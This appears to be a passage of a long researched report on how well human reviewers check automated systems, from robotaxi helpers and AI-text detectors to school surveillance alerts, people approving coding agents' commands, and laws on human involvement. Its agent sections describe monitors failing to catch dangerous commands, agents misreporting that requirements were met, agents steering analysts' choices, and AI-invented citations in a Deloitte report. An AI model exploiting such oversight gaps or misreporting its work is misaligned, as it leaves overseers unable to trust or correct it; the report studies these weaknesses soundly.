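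Markey also objects that the helpers in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo trains them in local US road rules and tests them on each type of request. Whether this is an adequate substitute for a US licence depends on how often they make mistakes compared with their American colleagues, which Waymo could measure from its own logs.

### The work itself

Waymo's helpers typically work nine-hour shifts, some overnight. Waymo measures their accuracy and speed, and team leaders coach them every month. A helper who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before handling live requests again. Random drug and alcohol tests cover 45% of helpers every three months.

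Some of these conditions are better than those in Uber's test cars. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, and tired helpers can log out for a break while the system sends their requests to someone else. But Waymo measures helpers' speed as well as their accuracy, which could encourage them to answer before they have understood a scene. Waymo's letter describes the monitoring in detail but omits the helpers' pay. According to the letter, outside contractors help supervise the overseas staff.

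### Who checks the shopping?

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers pick up goods and leave without paying at a till. Cameras and sensors track what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. In 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 purchases in 2022. Amazon called this inaccurate and said the reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the software, and checked only a small minority of purchases.

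The dispute is partly about what counts as a review. Labelling old footage to train the software does not affect the customer's bill, but deciding whether a shopper took one yoghurt or two is part of a cashier's job. Amazon could settle it by publishing how many bills depended on a person's decision.

### Hidden work or ordinary jobs?

Markey's investigators describe remote helpers as largely unknown to the public and accuse the companies of hiding how autonomous their cars are. Waymo and another robotaxi company, Zoox, had both published explanations of these jobs in 2024, so their existence was not a secret. The accusation is stronger when applied to how much help the cars receive, which the companies still refuse to disclose.

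There is also a reasonable case that this is ordinary, useful employment. Driverless taxis need mechanics, electricians and cleaners, and Waymo emphasises the jobs it creates for them. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviews a depot worker about the less pleasant parts of the job, such as removing human faeces from back seats. Helping a car that needs assistance from an office is not obviously a worse job than driving a taxi, and one person can assist many cars.

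A passenger has no reason to think differently about how well a robotaxi drives after learning that someone cleans it, but might after learning that it often needs a person's advice. A company can therefore treat its helpers well and still mislead customers about what the software can do alone.

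## Schools and universities: cheating flags, safety alerts and calculated grades

When software flags an essay as AI-written, the lecturer usually has no record of how it was written, because the student wrote it elsewhere and handed in only the finished text. Waymo, by contrast, can search its logs to find out whether a remote helper gave a car the right answer. Schools also use software to look for weapons and for signs that a pupil is in danger. Staff can often find out whether these alerts are right, though not always in time.

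### What a lecturer can check

Plagiarism software points to a source, so a lecturer can compare the two texts. An AI-text detector produces a label or a percentage based on patterns of style that are more common in machine-written prose, and gives the lecturer no source to compare with the student's work.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) lists several things that a score of "98% AI-generated" could mean, including the chance that AI generated the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, and the share of the text that resembles AI writing. The lecturer can't tell from any of these whether the student broke a rule. A student who wrote every argument and then used a chatbot to tidy the English may have done only what the course allows.

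Other evidence is easier to check. A lecturer can look up whether the books and articles in a reference list exist. A document's revision history can show whether the text was written over a week or pasted in all at once. The lecturer can also ask the student to explain the argument, although a student who wrote the essay may struggle out of nerves, and one who cheated may have studied it enough to explain it well. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the student's own explanation, with a detector's score as one input at most.

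### How often detectors are wrong

Much of the detectors' bad reputation goes back to a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which *Who Wrote This?* recounts. They ran 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged 61.3% as AI-written on average. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, so checking with another detector would not have cleared those writers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false alarm rate fell to 11.6%.

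Newer commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes of this kind. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part, and they found no sign that it was biased against international applicants' writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), another detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts.

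However, the same detector labelled many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The miss rate also depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten the abstracts, so a good test result may not hold for the next model.

Karr and colleagues tested the effects of editing or disguising a text. They had an AI model rework 306 abstracts published in 2013–15 in different ways, then ran the results through software sold to evade detectors.

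| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| AI rewrote the abstract to improve the prose | 64% | 38% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| Any AI version, after disguise | 1.5% | 4% |

The study concludes that honest editing with AI carries a higher risk of punishment than disguised cheating. This conclusion is fair for courses that permit AI editing, but the study's instructions to the AI allowed more than grammar correction, and some lecturers would forbid that much rewriting. The study also did not check whether the disguised texts still made sense, so a student who cheated this way might escape the detector but hand in a worse essay.

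These results have limits for anyone marking coursework. Two of the studies used published abstracts, and none tested Turnitin's detector, which many universities have used. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that accuracy drops sharply on short answers. A low average can also hide a high rate of false flags for a few people. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) collects accounts from autistic writers who were falsely accused, including a professor accused over emails and a student who thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. These accounts don't show how common the problem is, but a test on 5,000 typical abstracts wouldn't either.

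### Can teachers tell?

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing, but many do no better than chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews tests of this ability. In one, 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of 17-year-olds and got 49.9% right. In another, 17 people reading personal statements got 56% right. But two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course scored 97% and 99%.

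Practice with AI may explain part of the difference. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with five people who regularly used language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 non-fiction articles, and neither paraphrasing nor attempts to make the text sound human fooled them. This is encouraging for universities willing to train a panel, but a lecturer marking alone has a harder job. There is little evidence so far on how well ordinary teachers do after training.

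Isley and colleagues tested whether five admissions officers could spot AI-written essays from their own programme. The researchers did not know who had written each essay, so they used GPTZero's labels as the answer key. Shown one essay labelled AI-written and one labelled human, the officers would have rated the AI-labelled essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as human. Some of the officers' apparent mistakes may have been errors by GPTZero.

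The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. The programme banned AI but did not screen for it. Even so, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics, the researchers estimate that the typical applicant who used AI was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in. Unmeasured differences between applicants could account for some of that. I worry less about rule-breakers losing their places than about honest applicants whose style looks suspicious, who may be rejected without being accused and so have no chance to defend themselves.

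### Eighteen false accusations

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag many innocent students if most students are innocent. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900. The lecturer receives 98 flags, of which 80 are right and 18 are wrong, and gets no warning about the 20 AI-written essays the detector missed.

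The 10% figure is plausible. Turnitin reported that 10% of recent Australian university submissions contained more than 80% AI-written text (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*), though that number also comes from a detector. The next table shows how much the results depend on the 10% figure and on the false alarm rate.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False alarm rate | True accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
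|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 16 | 20 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 80 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

In a class where hardly anyone cheats, most of the accused students are innocent, even though the detector's error rates are the same as before. The last row uses the false alarm rate that Pangram achieved on abstracts. If it achieves the same rate on coursework, the old objection that detectors accuse too many innocent students becomes much weaker, at least for students who used no AI.

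False alarms also accumulate over a degree. At a 2% false-alarm rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 55% chance of at least one false flag, if each essay carries the same independent risk. In practice, the same students are probably falsely flagged repeatedly, because a person's style does not change much between essays.

A lecturer could in principle clear the 18 students, but rereading their essays for a robotic tone relies on the same sort of evidence the detector used. Prose smooth or formulaic enough for the software to flag may well seem machine-written to a person too. Review adds most when the lecturer considers evidence the detector didn't have, such as a draft or a conversation with the student.

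### Proving innocence at Australian Catholic University

According to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" but gave no total. She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

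These figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI. Even if ACU upheld all 10 of the others, AI could account for half of the confirmed breaches only if ACU confirmed just 10 AI breaches. The other 80 AI referrals would have ended without a confirmed AI breach, which is far more than a quarter. Perhaps the documents are wrong, or ACU found many of these students guilty of some other offence. ACU will not disclose how many students it wrongly accused.

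Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. A paramedic student received a report that highlighted 84% of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting.

ACU asked students for their handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories. Like Robodebt's recipients, the students had to gather evidence against an accusation that the institution had not substantiated. Students who plan essays in their heads have no notes to send. Broadley said ACU no longer makes such requests.

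Turnitin advises universities not to use its report as the sole basis for action against a student. Broadley said ACU immediately dismissed any case that rested on the report alone, but Bergin's documents and emails indicate that staff regularly relied on it alone. Both accounts could be partly true if ACU dismissed such cases only once an investigator opened the file, but the months of waiting before then still harm the student.

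ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. By then the university had known about problems for more than a year, according to the internal documents. Staff told Bergin they lacked the time and knowledge to handle the cases. When a student complained about a ten-week wait, ACU cited high volumes and too few staff.

A University of Melbourne student told the student union, UMSU, about a hearing that lasted about five minutes. The panel asked only whether there was any reason the writing might have been flagged as AI-generated, and said it knew how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation a week later. The hearing probably could not have established much, since neither side had anything to examine except the flag.

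### Recordings that someone has to watch

Exam proctoring software gives a reviewer more evidence. It records students through their webcams while they take an exam at home, and flags events such as a second face, a voice or a long look away from the screen. A reviewer can resolve some of these flags quickly by watching the recording, for instance if the second face was a toddler's. The recording is less useful when a student stares at the wall, because people also do that when they think.

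Reviewing flagged exams takes time. If the software flags 60 of 300 exams and each needs ten minutes, the lecturer has ten hours of video to watch on top of the marking. Lecturers may ignore the flags, which makes the software useless, or, worse, treat them as proof of cheating. A university can find out which is happening by recording how many flagged sessions staff opened and how many of those they cleared.

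### The cancelled gun alert

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers did get it right. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting outside with friends after football practice, eating crisps. Software called Omnilert, which searches the school district's camera images for guns, sent an alert about him. This is the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

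| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police liaison review the image and cancel the alert. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. |

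Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. They found an empty Doritos bag.

Under the district's rules, only the safety staff decide whether to call the police. Everyone else receives alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal tried to contact the safety staff but learned of the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

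Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each independently had a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one would do so is 14%. Uber's Kraków team said it needed two people to agree before it closed an account, whereas with the school alert one person could restart a response that three others had stopped.

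The district had also sent out thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police, so reviewers routinely filtered out almost all of them. School officials said that the system had worked as intended, and they were right in the narrow sense that the software is supposed to pass doubtful images to people. The process failed after the review, when the cancellation did not withdraw the first message from anyone's phone.

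The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of texts, and train staff twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, because the district supplied no attendance logs. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the report also says that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and has retrained its administrators.

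Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias because the software detects objects and does not use race, and attributed the alert to the position and movement of Allen's hand. That explains this alert, but software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about one racial group than another. As in hiring, such a bias would show only across many cases.

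On 17 November 2026 Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, the complaint alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four, and that Omnilert's own human reviewers had seen the image first and passed it on. If so, one reviewer accepted the image, three rejected it, and a principal then accepted it again. The committee wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. That seems a better safeguard than more training, because it would still work when someone misses a text.

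### Monitoring what pupils write

Software from the company Gaggle scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of suicide, violence or bullying. According to The Hechinger Report, Gaggle's staff review the flagged text and alert the school if they think the matter could be serious. School staff then decide what to do, so there are two rounds of human review.

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts from Gaggle in ten months. According to an Associated Press analysis reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. If Gaggle's staff screened these alerts in the usual way, a person had already reviewed the non-issues and passed them on to the school. In one case, the school called in a photography class over suspected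 nudity in their pictures. Gaggle had deleted the pictures, so only students with their own copies could show that they contained no nudity.

A high share of false alarms can be worth tolerating in safety alerts. If one alert in three leads a counsellor to a child in trouble, many parents would accept the other two. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022) reports that the Seguin school district in Texas credits an alert with letting its crisis team reach a student who was having suicidal thoughts. In a district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a trafficking victim deliberately typed messages on a school system, knowing that staff would read them.

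The number of lives such software saves is much harder to establish. Gaggle claimed it saved 1,408 in one year, based on reports from schools and on flagged texts that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan (Education Week, 2021). Counting every plan as a death prevented must overstate the effect, because not everyone with a plan would have died without the alert.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* offers better evidence about a competing product. It compares 65 US counties where schools kept using the software with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021–22 they were 26.4% lower in the counties with the software. But those counties chose to buy it, and may also have done more for pupils' mental health in other ways. The result is a good reason to run a proper trial, but the study cannot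 separate the software's effect from the effect of what counsellors did with the alerts.

A school's response to an alert can also seriously harm a student over a harmless remark. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about her tan made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a school chat. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. She spent the night in a cell after a strip search, according to her mother. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated it as a teachable moment. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves staff little room to decide that a child was joking.

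In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but nobody has published how many were. A lawyer quoted by Lurye says many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

Lawrence let its Gaggle contract end in summer 2025 and moved to a similar service, ManagedMethods. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that nine current and former students are suing the district over the monitoring, and that a jury trial is due in January 2027. The district denies violating their rights. A judge has ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for withholding public records about the change of software. The figures on false alarms also became public through a records request. Monitoring companies do not publish their false-alarm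 rates, so parents elsewhere can learn them only if the school keeps count and agrees to share.

### England's calculated grades

In 2020, the pandemic stopped school exams in England, so teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then calculated grades using a formula that relied heavily on each school's results in earlier years, and teachers had no say at this stage.

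In a simplified example, a teacher predicts top grades for five students in a class of 20, at a school where two students a year usually get the top grade. The formula gives it to the first two in the ranking and moves the other three down. The third-ranked student loses her top grade because of how other students did in previous years, and nothing her teacher knows about her can change that.

The teacher is in a similar position to the housing benefit clerk, who enters information but never sees the decision. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students fared worst, according to the EDPS. Ofqual's external advisory group also had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

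Students protested when the results came out in August, and within days the government let them have their teachers' predicted grades instead. The reversal did not prove the predictions right, since teachers had predicted higher grades than earlier classes achieved and no exams had been held to check either set of grades. Individual appeals would have been a poor remedy because the students objected to the formula itself. The students had one advantage over the people caught up in Robodebt, whose letters arrived one household at a time, because they all got their results on the same morning and could compare them.

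## Office and software work: people approving what AI agents produce

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, editing files and running programs, with little human help. Reviewing its work involves fewer yes-or-no questions and far more reading than the job of a bail judge, who gets a score and makes one decision in each case. Someone who gives an agent a morning's work gets back a finished report or several thousand lines of code, with a long log of what the agent did.

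People may not have time to read all the work their AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents waiting for human input also cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic is an extreme case because it has built its work around agents, but other offices that adopt them will face the same problems.

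### Approving one command at a time

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask permission before each action. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a coding study, Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automatic check that uses a separate AI classifier to screen each action, blocked 937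 of the same commands (89%).

The testers would have added little as a second check after auto mode. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer who might wipe out a week's work. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this test. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the check wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones, it stops about 11 safe commands for each dangerous one. That may be tolerable, because the agent can usually find another route or ask the user. Even with these caveats, 13.6% is so low that routine approval looks like a very weak safeguard. Gomes and McPeak report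 in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people at Cursor, which also offers an automatic alternative, stop reading carefully after enough requests.

Many users had stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

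Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each of the agent's actions to monitoring it and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of mistakes caught. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

People do read some requests before responding. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work, though some of those rejections may only mean that the user had a new idea. A plan comes once, and it is easier to change than finished code. Companies could also require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that these make up only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take. Claude classified the actions for this estimate, and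 Anthropic could not fully check the classifications by hand.

### Finding a mistake in the agent's log

If people don't approve each step, they have to judge the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this in three studies of 12 people each, all of whom worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and shows its steps with screenshots.

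In the first study, participants asked an AI agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

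The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants noticed wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet. Each display came with different questions, so some of the gap may reflect how hard those questions were. A flowchart may also mislead people because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as copying the wrong price. Several participants explained that they had accepted wrong answers because the steps looked sensible.

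For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist, with links to the evidence for each item. Each person in a new group judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants who caught a mistake took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old, although with so few people the difference could be chance.

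The new display also made people who accepted a wrong answer more confident, raising their confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers had written the checklist from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick, which made the mistake harder to doubt.

The mistake may also lie far back in the log, where a person who reads only the last page would miss it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude examine 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The first error typically came 18% of the way through, long before the failure was visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

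### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Code should be easier to check than a web search, because the reviewer can run it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it had a "silent defect", which broke a requirement but passed the tests. Participants could not finish a task until the tests passed, and the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

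One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results, or 39%. They were confident about the others too, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they failed to fix. The researchers used recordings and logs to trace how far each attempt got:

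| Stage reached | Attempts (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects without a targeted check.

Almost no participants approved the agent's work without checking it. The largest group of failures came from people who checked the wrong thing, for example by rerunning an old example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five attempts, participants obtained proof of the defect but misread it. A manager who only counted checks would have thought these reviewers were diligent.

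Counting keystrokes would also mislead the manager. In the attempts that fixed the defect, participants spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% in the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The successful attempts also took almost twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks and then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although their confidence barely changed. Feedback probably helped, and the bail researchers recommended it for judges too. But practice may explain part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Few office workers get such a clear warning that the next piece of work may contain a hidden mistake.

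A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result needs repeating, but it fits Bainbridge's warning about people who monitor a machine that usually works.

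Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. An agent can therefore help beginners produce code they cannot check, and the problem would grow if experienced programmers lost some of their skill.

The 39% comes from short tasks with defects the researchers had planted, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so it is not a general catch rate for programmers. Defects in large projects could be harder to catch because nobody can hold all the code in mind, or easier because the reviewers know the product and several people may look at the same change.

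### When both options are defensible

Some choices have no right answer to check against, such as an analyst's choice between two reasonable statistical methods that lead to different advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume the expert still makes such decisions when an agent does the work.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a dataset and Claude Code to help them. In the scenario, as described in 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a fictional farming cooperative had to decide whether to offer an advice service to all its farms or end it. The analysts made four decisions about method and then a recommendation. For each one, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for its option, and the analysts did not know that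 the option had been picked at random.

Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been chance (p = 0.069), but by then the earlier choices had shaped the analysis. In an unplanned test, the agent's preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

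Both options were reasonable, so the analysts were not wrong to agree, and they may even have found the arguments convincing. But the agent would have argued just as confidently for the other option if the coin had landed differently. If many research teams use the same agent, they may reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The result is also a problem for answerability. More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who asked these analysts for their reasons would get good ones, but wouldn't learn that chance had decided which arguments the analysts heard.

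### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte submitted a report to Australia's employment department that cited works that do not exist. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which examined the system that automatically penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. It accepted the report and published it on its website.

Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors. One reference credited a law professor at the same university with a book Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside the professor's field. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version that removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed the use of an AI language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations still stood.

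Two organisations could have checked the references before an outsider did. Rudge's knowledge of the field made one title look odd at a glance, but a junior employee or a simple program could have found the same problem by searching for each title in a library catalogue. A reference to a real book that doesn't support the claim would have been much harder to spot.

### Can automatic checks replace reading?

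Many software engineers would answer that people should stop trying to read everything, and for much routine work they would be right. Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that, in scoped tasks, verification is moving from the person to evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. A program can run thousands of tests overnight without the lapses in concentration that affect people, and the comparison with human testers shows that an automatic check can be far better at stopping dangerous commands.

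The silent defects passed every supplied test because none of the tests checked the requirement they broke. Some participants asked the agent to write more tests, which can help, but an agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. The person needs to ask what should happen when a customer gets a full refund and make sure a test covers it, but doesn't have to read every line of code.

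A second AI model can read the entire log, which few people will do. Wang and colleagues judge that independent AI reviewers could have caught most of the failures they studied. But they didn't run such reviewers and looked only at failed runs, so they can't say how often a reviewer would reject good work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a model from a different family was a more useful reviewer than the model that produced the answers.

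Computer-checked proofs give the strongest assurance. The agent writes a mathematical proof that a program always meets a stated requirement, and a small, trusted program checks each step. If the proof passes, nobody has to read it, but someone still has to read the requirement to see whether it leaves anything out. For example, a proof that a billing program adds up all charges correctly would be valid even if the program ignored every refund.

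People therefore still have to decide what the work should achieve, and they often work this out only as they go along. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. No test or second model could have established which was correct, but the agent could have asked. Claude Code already stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

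How an agent asks may affect the answer. 凤凰网 reports that after the trial with analysts, the researchers suggested that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not keep the agent from swaying the user, because analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

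## What laws ask of the human reviewer, and whether the evidence supports them

When software helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, the law often requires a person to take part. Some laws require only that a person be involved, while others specify the knowledge and authority that person needs. The main EU, British and Californian rules don't set a minimum share of the software's errors that the reviewer must catch.

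### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law behind the Amsterdam ruling against Uber, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. They must then usually let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

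The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having someone sign every decision unread. European regulators tried to prevent this with guidance saying that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

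The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would say it had made no decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. An employee's signature on the refusal therefore does not by itself rule out an automated decision.

The court did not say how strong the influence must be. The Polish job centres would clearly qualify, because advisers there almost never changed a classification. It would be harder to decide whether the bail tool qualifies, since mid-Atlantic judges often overrode it.

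According to Green, European and British guidance warns organisations that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. This is an unreliable test of involvement, because frequent agreement may only mean that the software is accurate. By this measure, a reviewer who overturns many correct decisions would look more independent than one who makes no mistakes.

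The UK has taken a more permissive approach since 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of its own data protection regulation replaced Article 22. Organisations can generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and makes the extent of profiling relevant to whether involvement is meaningful. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets the government specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

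For many decisions, British law therefore relies on a person to intervene afterwards if the claimant asks. This may correct few errors. Michigan, for example, later reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

California's privacy regulations, finalised in 2025, define human involvement more precisely. Businesses that use software to make significant decisions have extra duties from January 2027 unless a person does the deciding. That person must:

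- know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
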